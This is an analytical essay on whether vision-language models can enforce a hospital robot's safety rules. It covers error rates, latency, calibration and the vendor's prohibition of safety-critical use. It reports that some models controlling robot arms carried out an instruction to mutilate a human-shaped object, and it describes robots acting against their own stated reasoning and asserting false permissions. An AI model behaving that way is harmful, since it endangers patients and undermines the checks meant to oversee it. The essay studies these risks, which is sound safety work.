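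If a hospital robot had the same 2.1% error rate and handled 50 safety-related instructions in a shift, it would get about one wrong. The proximity test uses the same 1-metre distance as the ward's rule, but ER 2 was wrong in 7% of cases, and the score does not separate missed people from false alarms. The test also covers people in general, whereas the ward's rule protects only patients under treatment.

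### Judging a scene and acting in one

Identifying the danger in a video does not show that a model could keep a robot from causing harm. The model receives a scene that someone has already framed, usually with the important object in view, and it has as long as it needs to answer. A robot has to point its camera the right way, notice the danger while doing something else, and choose an action that its body can carry out in time.

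The robot may also produce a sensible explanation and then do something that contradicts it, which Sinha and colleagues call reasoning-action misalignment. Even when the plan is sound, the robot can carry out the movement badly, as when it correctly decides to pick up a bag of crisps and then crushes it.

According to Utomo, the planner ER 2 scored 74.0% on ordinary tasks when its instructions went to a person operating a robot by remote control, and 60.0% when they went to a vision-language-action model on a real robot. This suggests how much the result can depend on who or what carries out the instructions. A person can make up for an imprecise instruction, including one about safety, but the robot's model may not.

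Some evidence comes from models that control robots directly. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six current language models control of two robot arms and told them to carry out four unsafe tasks, with 20 trials for each task. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials, but GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol were not among them. Refusing in most trials is also a low standard for a safety check, because a model that meets it may still accept an instruction it refused on the previous attempt.

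These instructions were openly harmful, which is the easier case. The hospital robot is more likely to receive a harmless instruction that becomes dangerous while the robot carries it out, such as a delivery that takes it past an open wound. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear, but they do not say how many times they tried this or how often it failed.

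Better evidence will be hard to collect because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, testing safety in the real world is unsafe by definition, slow and expensive. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on questions, simulations and small numbers of real trials, and nobody has settled how to combine these into a trustworthy estimate. The review also recommends scores that account for severity. Two robots that both score 98% would not be equally safe if one spilled water when it failed and the other spilled acid.

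### Vague terms without a written cut-off

A language model's main advantage is in interpreting vague terms. When a nurse steps away from a patient to fetch a bandage, a model that can see the uncovered wound and the open dressing pack may conclude that the treatment isn't over. It may also recognise that a nurse who beckons to the robot is making an exception, even if no programmer listed that exception.

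The cut-off still exists, but nobody has written it down. It depends on the model's weights and can shift with the wording of the rule, the camera angle or the model version, so an engineer cannot move it by changing a number. Updates are a particular problem because a new version may interpret every rule on the ward slightly differently, all at once. The robot's owner may not be able to postpone an update. Utomo notes that Google scheduled ER 1.6 to shut down on 31 August 2026, a month after releasing its successor. That change was an improvement, but a hospital would still need to run a fixed set of scenarios with known answers before each update.

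### Errors the model brings with it

Language models sometimes produce complete, believable statements that are false, such as "the nurse has given permission", whereas a faulty sensor usually produces a missing or implausible reading. If the false statement enters the robot's evidence, a later formula or gate will treat it like any other fact. A designer can reduce this risk by accepting certain facts only from a particular source. For example, permission could count only if the nurse pressed a button or entered it in the ward's records.

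The model also needs to be well calibrated, so that it asks for help when it is likely to be wrong. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot that asks too often can overwhelm the people who answer. Neither SafeGate nor GPT-4o alone found the right balance in the 230-command test.

Delay limits where in the controller the model can go. Google's streaming service for ER 2 accepts at most one camera image per second, according to Utomo, and the hospital robot travels a metre in that time. Hansen and Xu also found that ER 2 was off by 0.96 seconds on average when locating the moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. That is precise enough to decide when a treatment has ended, but not when to brake. A model can stay out of the fast loop by supplying constraints in advance, as in the semantic safety filters that Brunke's group built. This works only if the scene doesn't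 change before the next update.

If one model both plans the route and interprets the rules, it may mistake a treatment for a visit in both roles, just as a governor that shares the controller's classifier misses the same patients the controller does. A check that uses other evidence, such as the treatment schedule, is more likely to catch the error.

Sinha and colleagues argue that a robot that can attempt almost any task may need an automatic guardrail with equally broad knowledge of what can go wrong, which would probably be another large model with the same weaknesses. They leave open whether physical and semantic safety will continue to need separate techniques. They also warn that splitting a robot into a semantic planner and a physical controller can create dangers that neither part would produce alone, if the two represent the world differently or fall out of sync.

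In a passage about the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, Google's safety page describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for the current version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including health care. Under those terms, a hospital could not use ER 2 to decide which patients its delivery robot has to avoid.
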